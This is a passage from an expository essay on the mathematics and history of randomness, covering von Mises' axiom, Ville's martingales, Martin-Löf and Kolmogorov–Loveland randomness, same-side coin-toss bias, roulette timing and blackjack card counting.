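infinitely often, and goes beyond it by any chosen percentage only finitely often. The same is true of −dₙ, the lead of the ones. After a million tosses the formula gives about 2,290, which is 2.3 times the standard deviation of the lead. After a trillion tosses it gives about 2.6 million, or 2.6 standard deviations.

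So the ones must take the lead infinitely often, but in Ville's sequences they never do. Ville himself used an earlier result by Paul Lévy. For any countable set of selection rules, some sequence passes them all and still breaks a law that a fair coin obeys with probability one. No finite record can break this law, because it concerns infinitely many tosses.

### The dispute at Geneva and afterwards

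French custom barred Ville from publishing his proofs before the university accepted his thesis, so his supervisor, Fréchet, presented the result in his lecture at the Geneva conference of October 1937. Fréchet thought it was fatal to von Mises' theory, for three reasons. The law of the iterated logarithm for infinite sequences could be proved in Kolmogorov's theory but not in von Mises'. Von Mises' definition of a collective also admitted sequences that never occur in practice, and his theory left out betting strategies that win.

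Wald protested that critics who had attacked the theory for excluding too many sequences were now attacking it for excluding too few. He doubted that every law about infinite sequences deserved the same weight as the convergence of frequencies. He also proposed to exclude Ville's sequences by rejecting any sequence on which what he called a singular rule from the list bets infinitely often. On a fair coin, a singular rule makes only finitely many bets, with probability one. One such rule bets each time the capital of Ville's gambler passes another whole number. With a fair coin that capital stays bounded and the bets stop, but on one of Ville's sequences they go on forever.

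Fréchet admired the idea but said it spoiled the simplicity of von Mises' theory, and nobody developed it further. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that applying it to all computable singular rules gives exactly the sequences that Per Martin-Löf defined as random thirty years later.

Von Mises, who was not at Geneva, replied in the published proceedings that he accepted Ville's theorem but did not see it as an objection to his theory. He admitted that he did not understand Ville's theory of martingales. William Feller, reviewing Ville's first note, could not see why anyone would want such a result, and Lévy wrote to Fréchet in 1964 that he had never quite understood Ville's definition. Church did not mention Ville in 1940. Doob brought martingales into mainstream mathematics, giving Ville full credit but treating them as part of Kolmogorov's theory.

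Von Mises' calm was consistent with his view of probability zero, which allowed an outcome to keep occurring with limiting frequency zero. The frequency of such an outcome can only approach zero from above, so he was already familiar with one-sided convergence.

In *Roots of Randomness*, van Lambalgen defends von Mises against all three of Fréchet's objections. We see only finite sequences, and von Mises' theory can prove the finite form of the law of the iterated logarithm. He used infinite sequences as a convenience for deriving results about finite ones, not to describe infinite experiments. He also had no reason to demand that a collective satisfy every law that has probability one. Someone who starts from the coin's physical tendency to land heads may expect its tosses to obey all such laws. For von Mises, however, a statement that a property of infinite sequences has probability one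 is about a collective whose members are infinite sequences, and it does not require every member to have the property.

Van Lambalgen also argues that Ville's theorem covers less than it seems to. The axiom requires a rule to preserve the frequency only if the rule bets infinitely often. "Bet whenever the ones are ahead" would do so on a fair coin, but it never bets on Ville's sequence, so the sequence passes that rule automatically. The theorem is informative mainly about rules with a limited memory, such as those that look at the last few results. We could require every rule to bet infinitely often, but not if the list contains all computable rules, because some of those bet only after a bias that a fair coin never shows.

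Van Lambalgen calls the objection about betting strategies "undoubtedly correct, but not very serious", because von Mises wanted axioms from which he could derive the laws of probability, and selection rules are enough for that. Van Lambalgen also describes a casino that wins on heads and issues a new coin every day. On day n the coin lands heads with probability ½ + 1/(2√(n + 1)). A state inspector tosses it once a day and records the result. The bias fades, so no selection rule changes the limiting frequency in his record. But a gambler betting on the record could grow rich by staking 1/√(n + 1) of his capital on heads on day n. The inspector therefore adopts a stricter definition of randomness, and the casino changes the probability to ½ + 1/(2(n + 1)). His record now meets the definition, but customers still lose. On day 30 the house has an edge of 1/31, or 3.2%.

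The story shows that a stricter definition would not have protected the customers, who play all day with one coin while the inspector tosses a different coin each day. But the omission still matters, because von Mises based his axiom on the experience of casinos, where players constantly vary their stakes and still fail. That experience supports Ville's stronger condition as much as it supports the axiom. The axiom is strong enough for the product rule, but "impossibility of a gambling system" overstates what it guarantees.

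In *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, Zaffora Blando (2015) agrees that the objections to von Mises' definition of randomness convince only those who already reject his frequency interpretation. But she finds other arguments against that interpretation convincing, especially since von Mises wanted to reconnect probability with experience.

### Martin-Löf's tests

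Few people worked on random sequences in the 1940s and 1950s. Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who had learned Russian during his military service, went to Moscow in 1964 to study with Kolmogorov. He first tried to define a random infinite sequence as one whose initial stretches are all as complex as possible, but found that no such sequence exists. In 1966 he published a definition based on statistical tests.

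Randomness cannot mean obeying every law that has probability one, because no sequence does. Each individual sequence has probability zero, so "differs from this sequence" is a law with probability one, and the sequence itself breaks it. Martin-Löf avoided this problem by admitting only laws whose exceptions a program can confine to sets of ever smaller probability. His tests have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each level k, a program lists finite strings, and the sequences that begin with one of these strings must have a total probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. A sequence fails the test if it begins with a listed string at every level, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test.

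For Ville's sequences, we can let level k contain every string of 4ᵏ tosses in which the ones never outnumber the zeros at any point. The probability of getting such a string is below the limit of 1/2ᵏ at every level. For example, it is 0.375 for 4 tosses, where the limit is 0.5, and 0.196 for 16 tosses, where the limit is 0.25. Ville's sequences begin with a string from every level, so they fail the test.

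There are only countably many programs, so an infinite sequence of fair tosses passes all the tests with probability one. Martin-Löf also proved that a single universal test rejects every sequence that any of the tests rejects. A Martin-Löf random sequence obeys the law of large numbers, the law of the iterated logarithm and practically every other standard law that holds with probability one.

### Schnorr's objection

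Claus-Peter Schnorr, who had come across martingales without reading Ville's book, connected them with Martin-Löf's tests in a 1971 book. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no martingale in a certain wide class grows without limit on it. For each martingale in this class, a program can print increasing numbers that approach the gambler's capital, without showing how close they are.

Schnorr thought this class too wide, because a gambler cannot work out his stakes without knowing how close the approximation is. He considered computable martingales, whose values a program can calculate to any precision. A sequence is computably random if no computable martingale grows without limit on it. Schnorr proved that some sequences are computably random but not Martin-Löf random.

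Computable martingales are enough to rule out Ville's example. The gambler with the many funds only has to count zeros and ones, so his strategy is computable, and no computably random sequence keeps the zeros ahead forever. A computable selection rule that changes the frequency also gives a winning computable martingale, since the gambler can stake a small fixed fraction of his capital on the more common outcome. Every computably random sequence is therefore Church-random, but the converse is false by Ville's theorem.

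Schnorr preferred a still looser definition. He counted a gambler as winning only if his capital exceeds, infinitely often, some computable bound that grows without limit. Sequences on which no computable martingale wins in this sense are now called Schnorr random. Zaffora Blando weighs Schnorr's criticism of Martin-Löf against the arguments for other definitions and concludes that no single definition is correct. For a gambler, computable martingales seem the natural choice, because they include every strategy he could carry out.

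### Reading the terms out of order

Kolmogorov's rules for finite tables could read the terms in any order, and in 1966 Donald Loveland proposed allowing the same for infinite sequences. A Kolmogorov–Loveland gambler uses the terms he has already seen to choose which unread term to look at next and how much to bet on it. He may also look at a term without betting. A sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random if no computable strategy of this kind can win an unlimited amount on it.

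Loveland showed that this freedom can help even a gambler whose stakes are fixed, because in some Church-random sequences a computable out-of-order rule selects terms with a different frequency of ones. But it doesn't help him with the casino inspector's first record. He can use each toss only once, so in the long run he bets on coins arbitrarily close to fair, whatever order he reads them in. Free order is more powerful when combined with variable stakes. Merkle, Miller and colleagues (2006) showed this in *Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness and stochasticity* by proving that if a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence is divided into two halves, such as its even-numbered and odd-numbered terms, at least one half must be Martin-Löf random.

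The proof assumes that both halves fail the universal test, and it uses two gamblers. The program lists the failing strings gradually, and a gambler doesn't know how long to wait for them. The first gambler therefore reads even-numbered terms, without betting, until the program lists what he has read at level k. He then bets that the odd-numbered terms begin with one of the strings listed at level k by then. These strings have a total probability of at most 1/2ᵏ, so he can multiply his stake by 2ᵏ if he is right. The second gambler does the same with the halves exchanged. At each level, one half takes at least as long as the other to appear on the list, and the gambler who waited for the slower half wins his bet. At least one of the two therefore wins infinitely often.

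Every Martin-Löf random sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random. If a computable strategy wins on a sequence, then for each k the strings on which its capital exceeds 2ᵏ have a total probability of at most 1/2ᵏ, by Ville's inequality, and a program can list them. These lists form a Martin-Löf test that the sequence fails. Whether the converse is true was a major open problem when Merkle and colleagues wrote, and *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?* (Petrović, 2026) still treats it as open. But Petrović shows that the two notions are close. If you start at term 1 of any Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence, and go from term n to term 2n if it is a zero and to term 2n + 1 if it is a one, the terms you read form a Martin-Löf random sequence.

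In November 2026, Liu and Meng proved in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* that some Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequences are not Martin-Löf random. Their construction, which they found with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, uses parity equations. Suppose three terms somewhere in a sequence are random except that together they always contain an even number of ones. Someone who has seen all three can check this afterwards. A gambler profits only if he knows which three terms they are while one of them is still unread. He can then look at the other two and stake everything on the third.

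Liu and Meng hide large systems of such equations in infinitely many separate blocks of the sequence. If a block has r independent equations, random terms satisfy them all with probability 1/2ʳ. The equations can be described in far fewer than r binary digits by giving the block's number in a computable list of candidates. A Martin-Löf test can therefore include every system with a short enough description, and the sequence fails this test.

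The gambler has to identify the block among the candidates before he has finished reading it. With 1,000 equations, the block has a million terms scattered over a pool of 10²⁴, and the list has 10⁷² candidates, which can be numbered with about 240 binary digits. Liu and Meng show that any winning strategy can be replaced by a more cautious winning one, in which the squares of the fractions of capital staked add up to at most ½. Such a gambler can spread small bets over the pool, but each term belongs to very few of the candidates. Averaged over the list, the fractions he stakes on the block's terms add up to at most 1.4 millionths of his capital. The blocks are chosen so that his total gain from sure wins is limited over the whole sequence. His other bets are fair, so with probability one his capital stays bounded.

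Kjos-Hanssen (2026) reports in *Base dependence and lowness for Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness* that the theorem has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For a fair coin, the definitions now form a chain, with each class strictly smaller than the one below it.

| Class of sequences | Gamblers who must fail |
|---|---|
| Martin-Löf random | Those whose capital a program can approximate from below |
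| Kolmogorov–Loveland random | Those with a computable strategy who read the terms in any order |
| Computably random | Those with a computable strategy who read the terms in order |
| Church-random | Those with a computable selection rule and a fixed stake who read the terms in order |

In the last row, failing means that the gambler's average gain per bet tends to zero, while in the other rows it means that his capital stays bounded.

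Kjos-Hanssen also found a weakness in the Kolmogorov–Loveland definition. Whether a number counts as random can depend on the base it is written in. Each base-4 digit stands for two binary digits, so a gambler who reads a number in base 4 sees both at once. A gambler who reads it in binary can look far ahead along the even places before betting on the odd ones, as the two gamblers of Merkle and colleagues do. Kjos-Hanssen adapted Liu and Meng's construction by putting the hidden equations alternately in the even half and the odd half. The resulting number is Kolmogorov–Loveland random in base 4 but not in base 2. Martin-Löf, computable and Schnorr randomness do not depend on the base.

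## Coins and roulette wheels that can be measured

The gamblers in the previous section could vary their stakes and read the terms in any order, but they saw only zeros and ones. At a real table, a gambler can also look at the coin before the toss, or at the ball while it is still rolling.

### Why a coin tends to land as it started

In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicted that a coin tossed by hand lands on the side that started face up about 51% of the time, because it wobbles in flight. *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026), a tutorial on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, explains the mechanics with two arrows. The first sticks straight out of the face that starts on top, so it points straight up before the toss. The second is the coin's angular momentum, which for a spinning wheel points along the axle. If we ignore air resistance,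 the second arrow keeps its direction during the flight, and the first circles around it at a constant angle ψ, a motion called precession.

If the coin turns purely end over end, ψ is 90°, and the first arrow points upwards for exactly half of its circle. Most people's thumbs also make the coin spin a little in its own plane, like pizza dough in the air. Then ψ is less than 90° and the circle shifts towards the starting side. When the arrow has gone through an angle θ of its circle, the height of its tip is

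cos²ψ + sin²ψ × cos θ,

and the starting side is on top as long as this is positive. The second term is negative for half of the circle, but the first term raises the whole curve. For ψ = 60° the height is 0.25 + 0.75 × cos θ, which is negative for only 39.2% of the circle.

Small differences in the launch and the catch decide where in its circle a fast coin is when the hand closes on it. Diaconis and colleagues therefore treated every point of the circle as equally likely. The height is positive when cos θ is greater than −cot²ψ, so the chance of landing on the starting side is

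p = ½ + (1/π) × arcsin(cot²ψ)

for ψ between 45° and 90°. This gives 50.2% at 85°, 51.0% at 80° and 60.8% at 60°. Below 45° the coin wobbles without ever turning over. The formula does not cover coins that bounce on the floor.

To see which angles occur in practice, the three researchers tied ribbons to coins and filmed 27 tosses with a high-speed camera. The angles implied a same-side chance of about 51%. In *Are Coins Fair?*, Su justifies this use of mechanics by saying that it would take about 250,000 tosses to tell 51% from 50% with any confidence. That figure is too high, since a bias of one percentage point is already two standard errors in 10,000 tosses. But the bias may differ from one tosser to the next. At Berkeley, Janet Larwood tossed a coin 20,000 times, always starting with heads up, and got 10,231 heads. Priscilla Ku started with tails up and got 10,014 tails in 20,000 tosses.

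### The test with 350,757 tosses

*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48 people with 44 kinds of coin. Five students made about 15,000 tosses each for their bachelor's theses, 35 people joined tossing marathons of up to 12 hours, and most of the others answered a call on Twitter. They tossed in series of 100 and filmed themselves. Each tosser picked the first starting side of a series at random, caught the coin in the hand, noted which side landed up, and began the next toss with that side up. Dropped coins did not count.

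The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.77%, with a 95% interval from 50.60% to 50.94%. That is 2,700 more than half the tosses, an excess of about nine standard deviations. Heads came up on 50.01% of the tosses, so the coins themselves were fair.

Individual tossers' shares ran from 48.7% (of 1,600 tosses) to 60.1% (of 2,800). An unbiased tosser could get the lowest share by chance, but the highest is more than ten standard deviations above one half. A model that allows each person a different bias put the average share at 50.98%. The share began at about 51.5% and fell with practice. The researchers estimated that about 10,000 tosses, or ten hours of work, might be enough to remove the bias almost entirely.

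Four people had same-side shares above 53%. Without them, the overall share is 50.60%, still seven standard deviations from one half. Other methods of analysis, including those that Viechtbauer and Pawel discussed, supported the same conclusions. In an informal replication, McGaw had 820 people toss a coin ten times each, and the coin landed on its starting side in 50.87% of tosses, but 8,200 tosses are too few to be strong evidence on their own.

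The main weakness is that the tossers knew what the study was testing and may have influenced the results, deliberately or not. An audit of the videos confirmed that the tosses took place, but the recordings were too poor to show how much each coin wobbled. McGaw noticed that the people with the most extreme shares had visibly worse technique, which fits the theory. Still, nobody has measured wobble and bias in the same large group of tossers, and fatigue could also explain why the bias faded.

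### How the starting side affects the record

Suppose that a tosser's coins land on their starting side 50.8% of the time, and that he draws the starting side by lot before each toss. Whatever has happened so far, the next toss lands heads with probability

½ × 0.508 + ½ × 0.492 = ½.

His results are therefore independent tosses of a fair coin. They are Martin-Löf random with probability one, so every computable system that uses only the earlier results fails, including systems with variable stakes. But a spectator who sees the starting side and bets on it wins 50.8% of the time.

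Other ways of choosing the starting side produce different records from the same coin and the same thumb.

| How the tosser starts | Share of heads | Best rule for someone who sees only results | Share of bets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws the side by lot | 50% | None | 50% |
| Always heads up | 50.8% | Bet on heads every time | 50.8% |
| Same side up as it last landed | 50% | Bet that the last result repeats | 50.8% |

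The participants used the last of these methods because it made the results easier to record. Anyone with only a list of those results could have done at least slightly better than chance by using a selection rule of the kind von Mises had in mind.

Bartoš and colleagues calculated that a gambler who sees which side of the coin starts facing up gains 19 dollars on average from a thousand one-dollar bets. The standard deviation of his result is about 32 dollars, so he would lose money overall about one time in four. A roulette player loses 27 dollars on average over the same number of bets. For important decisions, Bartoš and colleagues advise hiding the starting side, which leaves the spectator with only the past results.

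### Timing the ball

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré used a kind of roulette wheel to explain how chance arises in a system that obeys exact laws. Red and black alternate round the wheel, so a slightly harder push can turn a win into a loss. Poincaré concluded that if the strength of the push varies smoothly from spin to spin, both colours come up equally often. He also assumed that nobody could measure the push accurately enough to predict the colour.

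But casinos keep taking bets for a while after the croupier has launched the ball. *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (Small and Tse, 2012) describes what a player can work out in that time. The ball runs around a sloping track against the outer rim, in the opposite direction to the wheel, and gradually slows. It leaves the rim when the square of its angular speed has fallen to (g/r) × tan α, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, r the radius of the track and α its slope. On a level table this speed is the same on every spin, however hard the croupier threw the ball. The ball then spirals down to a ring of metal deflectors, which also takes about the same time on every spin. So the player only has to predict when the ball will reach that speed and which part of the wheel will be underneath it then.

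Suppose, for example, that the ball is making one turn a second when the player times it, slows by a twentieth of a turn per second every second, and leaves the rim when its speed falls to half a turn a second. It leaves after 10 seconds and 7.5 turns. If the wheel turns the other way at a quarter of a turn per second, it makes 2.5 turns in that time. The ball has then made exactly ten turns relative to the wheel, so it leaves the rim above the same number it was above when the player timed it.

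The prediction is very sensitive to timing. A timing error of a hundredth of a second can mean that a ball measured at one turn a second was really doing 1.01. It then leaves the rim after 10.2 seconds, when the ball and the wheel have passed each other 10.25 times, so the prediction is wrong by a quarter of the wheel, or nine pockets. The model also does not describe how the ball bounces among the pockets after it hits a deflector, so a player can at best predict a region where the ball is more likely to land.

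This is enough to make a profit because the casino's advantage is only 2.7%. Thorp built a device for the purpose with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *The invention of the first wearable computer* (Thorp, 1998) reports that it was the size of a cigarette pack and that they finished testing it in Shannon's basement in June 1961. It gave an expected gain of 44% on bets on the most favoured eighth of the wheel, which is about five numbers. At 35 to 1, a gain of 44% means that the ball lands on one of the five about 20% of the time, instead of 13%. That summer Thorp and Shannon took the device to Las Vegas. Its predictions there were consistent with the laboratory gain, but a minor hardware problem kept them from sustained serious betting, so the 44% is an estimate.

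Thorp also found that a tilt of 0.2° was enough to make the ball leave the rim mostly on one side, which makes the result easier to predict. He saw such a tilt on about a third of the wheels he studied in Las Vegas.

Small and Tse tested two methods on a casino-grade wheel. In the first, a person pressed a button whenever the ball or the wheel passed a fixed point. This predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins. A bet on 18 numbers returns twice the stake when it wins, so the return was

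2 × 13/22 − 1 = +18%.

They summarize this as "an expected return of at least 18%", but 22 spins are far too few to support that claim. The standard error is about 21 percentage points, and a player guessing at random would do at least as well in about 22% of trials of this length. The ball also landed in the exact predicted pocket three times, which is more impressive because it would happen by luck in about 2% of trials.

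For the second method, Small and Tse mounted a camera above the wheel and recorded 700 spins. The ball landed in the predicted pocket significantly more often than expected by chance. It landed significantly less often in a pocket about a quarter of the wheel earlier, which it could have reached only by bouncing backwards. The counts for 30 of the 37 positions were within the usual range of chance. They do not report a return for these spins. The results show that the measurements help predict where the ball lands, but the size of a player's advantage is still uncertain. Small and Tse thought small adjustments by the casino could remove it.

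Players have tried the method in casinos. In 1977 and 1978 the physicists Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard and their colleagues took a computer hidden in a shoe to Las Vegas. In 2004 the police arrested three people who had won £1.3 million at the Ritz in London, reportedly with a laser scanner and mobile phones. The authorities decided the three had broken no law and let them keep the money.

### Wheels with a favourite number

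A bettor can exploit a worn or badly balanced wheel without timing the ball. In 1947 two students from Chicago, Albert Hibbs and Roy Walford, found such irregularities and profited from them, and *Life* magazine described their method in December under the title "How to Win $6,500". The more famous story concerns Joseph Jagger, an English mechanic who went to Monte Carlo in 1873. He is said to have had six assistants record every spin at six tables for five weeks and then to have bet on the numbers that came up most often on each wheel. The details vary between versions, and the usual figure for his winnings, £65,000, comes from a popular book of 1925.

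Suppose a number comes up once in 30 spins instead of once in 37. At 35 to 1, a player who bets on it every time has an edge of 36/30 − 1 = +20%. The number is hard to identify, though. In 3,700 spins it would come up about 123 times instead of 100, but on a fair wheel the luckiest of the 37 numbers often does about as well. If Jagger's assistants recorded 60 spins an hour for ten hours a day, they would have had 21,000 spins per table after 35 days. The number would then come up about 700 times instead of 568, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

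Such a wheel satisfies von Mises' axiom. Its results can form a collective in which one number has the limiting frequency 1/30, and no selection rule changes that frequency. The player wins because the casino pays as if the number were rarer. In the story, the casino stopped Jagger's winning streak by moving the wheels from table to table. The frequencies belonged to the wheels, so the results at any one table no longer came from a single collective. Jagger recovered by learning to recognise each wheel by its marks.

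### Independence between two collectives

Timing the ball or looking at the coin changes the frequency of an outcome among the spins or tosses a player chooses to bet on. This does not contradict the axiom, because von Mises' formula for selecting trials leaves out such observations. They form a second sequence, for example the list of the ball's speeds.

*Roots of Randomness* spells out von Mises' separate condition for the independence of two collectives. Two coins meet it if heads on the first coin keeps its limiting frequency among the tosses on which the second coin shows heads, even when the gambler also applies admissible selection rules before and after selecting those tosses. The tosser who draws his starting sides by lot produces one collective of starting sides and one of results. Each is random on its own, but heads has a frequency of 50.8% instead of 50% on the tosses that start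 with heads up, so the two are not independent.

Van Lambalgen used this condition to argue that Church was wrong to identify admissible rules with computable ones. Even the simplest problem about two coins, finding how often both show heads, requires assuming that one coin's results are an admissible guide for betting on the other. No program computes those results, so Church's definition does not cover the rule. Church's definition also guarantees randomness for only countably many of the sequences a gambler can select from a random sequence. But van Lambalgen proved that if a fair coin decides which terms to keep, the selected sequence is random with probability one, which suggests that far more rules are admissible than are computable.

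Van Lambalgen concluded that a rule is admissible when the process that decides when to bet is physically independent of the process that produces the results. A rule based on an unconnected second coin passes this test, and so, as far as anyone knows, does one based on the prime numbers. A rule based on the speed of the ball fails, because the speed helps to determine where the ball lands. A rule based on the starting side of a coin fails for the same reason. Van Lambalgen admitted that this test, like von Mises' reply to Kamke, does not define a fixed set of rules.

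The third tosser in the table shows that physical independence is not enough. Each of his results becomes the starting position of the next toss, so the earlier results are physically connected to the later ones. The physical test alone would therefore exclude the rule "bet that the last result repeats", and his record could count as random. Yet both tosses in a pair are heads 25.4% of the time instead of 25%, which violates the product rule that von Mises introduced the axiom to derive. Van Lambalgen avoids this problem by also accepting in advance any rule that follows a fixed prescription from the earlier results.

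### Levin's postulate

In the 1980 report *A Concept of Independence with Applications in Various Fields of Mathematics*, the computer scientist Leonid Levin postulated that a sequence produced by a physical process is independent of any sequence defined by a mathematical property that does not refer to physical events. This principle also covers the rules Church left out, such as betting on toss n if program n eventually stops.

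He measured independence with Kolmogorov's complexity, the length of the shortest program. The information that x and y share is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K(x) is the complexity of x and K(x, y) that of the pair. If x and y have nothing in common, describing both takes as long as describing each separately, and I is close to zero. A version of the postulate with an explicit limit is in Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first appeared in 1984. There, the information that a physical sequence shares with a mathematical one is less than the combined length of the description of the physical source and the definition of the mathematical sequence. For instance, the library of all mathematical publications shares very little information with the list of all true statements of arithmetic with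 fewer than ten billion symbols.

Levin supported the postulate with a theorem that no computation increases the information one object contains about another, and that random processes do so only with negligible probability. In his words, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" The physical processes we can explain combine computable and random steps, but he said the postulate itself cannot be proved, because the physical world has no mathematical definition.

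The postulate adds nothing for Church's rules, because a computable sequence contains so little information that by Levin's definition it is independent even of itself. It matters for rules like the one about programs that stop. Levin proved that a sequence obeys any given law that holds with probability one if it is Martin-Löf random and independent of a certain other sequence fixed in advance. If the postulate is true, a gambler who somehow obtained the list of programs that stop would still gain nothing by betting on a fair coin. The postulate also answers Kamke's objection, because his list of winning places cannot be specified without reference to the tosses.

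The starting side of a coin and the speed of a ball are physical events, so the postulate does not exclude them. The result may depend on them only slightly. If someone chose each starting side at random and made 350,757 tosses, as many as Bartoš and colleagues collected, with the same bias, the starting sides and results would share only about 60 bits of information in total. A roulette computer combines a mathematical formula with measurements, and only the measurements contain information about the spin. Without them, it could only print a list of bets in advance.

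### Is the axiom true by definition?

The axiom cannot fail if admissible rules are those independent of the results, and the test of independence is that the frequencies do not change. Whenever a rule changes a frequency, the axiom's defenders can say that the rule was inadmissible all along. Before 2007, most people who thought about coin tossing would have accepted a rule that chose bets by the starting side of a vigorous toss. Now that the data show a bias, the starting side counts as information about the outcome.

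The reasoning is not fully circular in these cases, because there is evidence of dependence other than the frequencies. Diaconis and colleagues derived the bias from the laws of motion and 27 filmed tosses, years before anyone had enough results to confirm it. Likewise, the equations for the ball show, before anyone has placed a bet, that its speed affects where it lands. When nobody knows a mechanism, however, only the frequencies can show whether a rule is independent, and the objection is correct.

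In the later version of his theory, von Mises weakened the axiom to an agreement to assume that the frequencies stay the same under the rules a problem needs. Such an agreement cannot be true or false, but using it can lead to wrong predictions. Someone who assumes that the starting and landing sides are independent must predict that coins land on their starting side half the time, and the 350,757 tosses refute this. As van Lambalgen put it, if a calculation gives the wrong answer, we know that the assumption was wrong. He thought this was enough for calculating, but not for explaining why probability works. A coin's behavior does not depend on which calculation we are going to make, so if the frequencies would have stayed the same for any of them, that must be a fact about the coin.

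Williamson (2022), in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, accepts that randomness is relative and uses von Mises' theory to define it as statistical independence from something specified, so a sequence is random only relative to that thing. Van Lambalgen (1993), in *Axioms for randomness*, instead treated randomness and independence as undefined notions governed by axioms, like points and lines in geometry. His axioms contradict the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, but are compatible with a weaker form that suffices for practical purposes. Because he does not define independence as unchanged frequencies, the axiom of randomness is not true by definition. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a particular coin's starting side is independent of how it lands.

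## Cards and chains: sequences that remember their past

A system can beat some sequences that involve chance, though people often assume otherwise. When the tosser starts each toss with the side that last landed up, chance plays a large part in his tosses, but anyone can use past results to beat the sequence slightly. Two small examples, a shuffled pack of cards and a chain of zeros and ones, show how this can happen.

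### A pack of 52 cards

A dealer shuffles 26 red and 26 black cards and turns them over one at a time. A player must say "the next card is red" exactly once before the pack runs out, and he may watch as many cards as he likes first. Every method of choosing when to speak wins exactly half the time, even waiting until more reds than blacks remain.

When the player makes his call, the unseen cards are in random order, so his chance of a red card would be the same if the dealer turned over the bottom card instead of the next one. The shuffle fixed the bottom card before he did anything, and that card is red in half of all shuffles.

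Suppose a player must call red once, just before a card is turned over from a shuffled 52-card pack, and he waits until the remaining reds first outnumber the remaining blacks. This happens in 26 packs out of 27 on average, and his call then wins 27/52 of the time, or 51.9%. In the other pack he has to call on the last card, which is always black, so he loses. His overall chance of winning is 26/27 × 27/52 = ½.

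A player who may sit out some cards does better. He bets one unit on red at even money whenever more reds than blacks remain. He knows the count before each bet, so this is a selection rule. On average he bets on 22 cards per pack and wins 13 of them, or 59%.

He never ends a pack with a loss. When a black card leaves a balanced pack, reds outnumber blacks among the remaining cards, and he has not bet on that black card. By the time the pack balances again, equal numbers of reds and blacks have been dealt, counting that first black, so the cards he bet on include one more red than black and he is one unit up. This happens four times per pack on average. He needs credit, though, because if the first 26 cards are all black, he loses 25 bets in a row before he starts to win.

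By varying his stakes, he can make the same profit on every pack. If r reds and b blacks remain, he stakes the fraction |r − b|/(r + b) of his capital on the commoner colour. With 15 reds and 10 blacks left, he stakes a fifth on red. A red then multiplies his capital by 1.2, which is 2 × 15/25, and a black by 0.8, which is 2 × 10/25. In general, each card multiplies his capital by

2 × (cards of its colour remaining) / (all cards remaining).

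Over the whole pack, the factor 2 appears 52 times and the denominators run from 52 down to 1. The numerators run from 26 down to 1 for the reds and again for the blacks, however the two colours are mixed. The product is always

2⁵² × 26! × 26! / 52! = 2⁵² / C(52, 26) ≈ 9.08,

where C(52, 26), about 496 trillion, is the number of possible orders of the colours. With two reds and two blacks the factor is 2⁴/6, or 2.67, as the table shows for the orders that begin with red.

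| Order | Capital after each card |
|---|---|
| Red, red, black, black | 1, 0.67, 1.33, 2.67 |
| Red, black, red, black | 1, 1.33, 1.33, 2.67 |
| Red, black, black, red | 1, 1.33, 1.33, 2.67 |

We can also picture 496 trillion helpers, one for each possible order of red and black cards, who share the player's capital equally. Each helper stakes everything he has on his own order, card by card, and the player's bets are the sum of theirs. All but one go broke, and the survivor doubles his money 52 times.

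His capital may fall a long way first. If the first 26 cards are all red, he has about a seven-millionth of his money left, and he then doubles it on each of the 26 black cards that remain.

### Blackjack

Casinos do not offer this game, but those in Nevada offered blackjack, also called twenty-one, in which the odds change for the same reason. Each player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The dealer must draw a card on 16 or less and stop on 17 or more. Time's *Beating the Dealer* contrasts the game with craps and roulette, where no play influences the next. In blackjack, every card that leaves the pack changes the odds in later rounds.

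In 1956 Roger Baldwin and three colleagues used desk calculators to work out how best to play blackjack, and put the player's edge at −0.62%. According to UC Irvine Libraries' *A Winning Hand*, Edward Thorp read their article before a trip to Las Vegas in 1958 and condensed the strategy onto a card that fitted into his palm. He then repeated the calculation on an IBM 704 and, in *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One* (1961), reported an edge of only −0.21% with a complete pack.

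More important, his program could find the best play for any set of remaining cards. Under the rules, there are more than 33 million different sets, too many to examine one by one, so he chose a few that differ from a full pack only in the number of cards of one value.

| Pack | Player's edge |
|---|---|
| Complete | −0.21% |
| No aces | −2.72% |
| No fives | +3.29% |
| No nines | −0.91% |
| 12 tens instead of 16 | −2.15% |
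| 20 tens instead of 16 | +1.89% |
| 24 tens instead of 16 | +3.94% |

The tens include jacks, queens and kings. Fives help the dealer most, because a five turns any weak total, from 12 to 16, into one from 17 to 21.

Thorp's simplest system is to bet the minimum until all four fives are gone, and then bet a large amount while enough cards remain for another deal. The player can make the large bet in only 3.5% to 10% of deals, depending on the number of players. Suppose he can make it in one deal out of 20, and he raises his stake from 1 unit to 100. In 1,000 deals he gains about 165 units on average from 50 large bets and loses a few units on the small ones. Luck on the large bets can still move his result by several hundred units either way.

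A second system tracks the proportion of tens. It gives the player an advantage almost half the time, and an advantage of more than 4% in about a tenth of deals.

Thorp called a strategy favourable if the player's fortune grows without limit, with probability one, while his bets stay below some fixed maximum. The maximum rules out the doubling system. He also set aside physical methods such as exploiting a defective wheel. He listed von Mises' *Probability, Statistics and Truth* among the works that had implied that no favourable strategy existed. The axiom of randomness does not rule out a favourable strategy in blackjack, because the results of successive rounds from one pack are not a collective.

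Dealing cards without replacing them does not guarantee a profit for the player either. Mathematicians later proved that counting cards gives no significant advantage in the French game trente-et-quarante or on the tie bet in Nevada baccarat.

### A chain that tends to repeat itself

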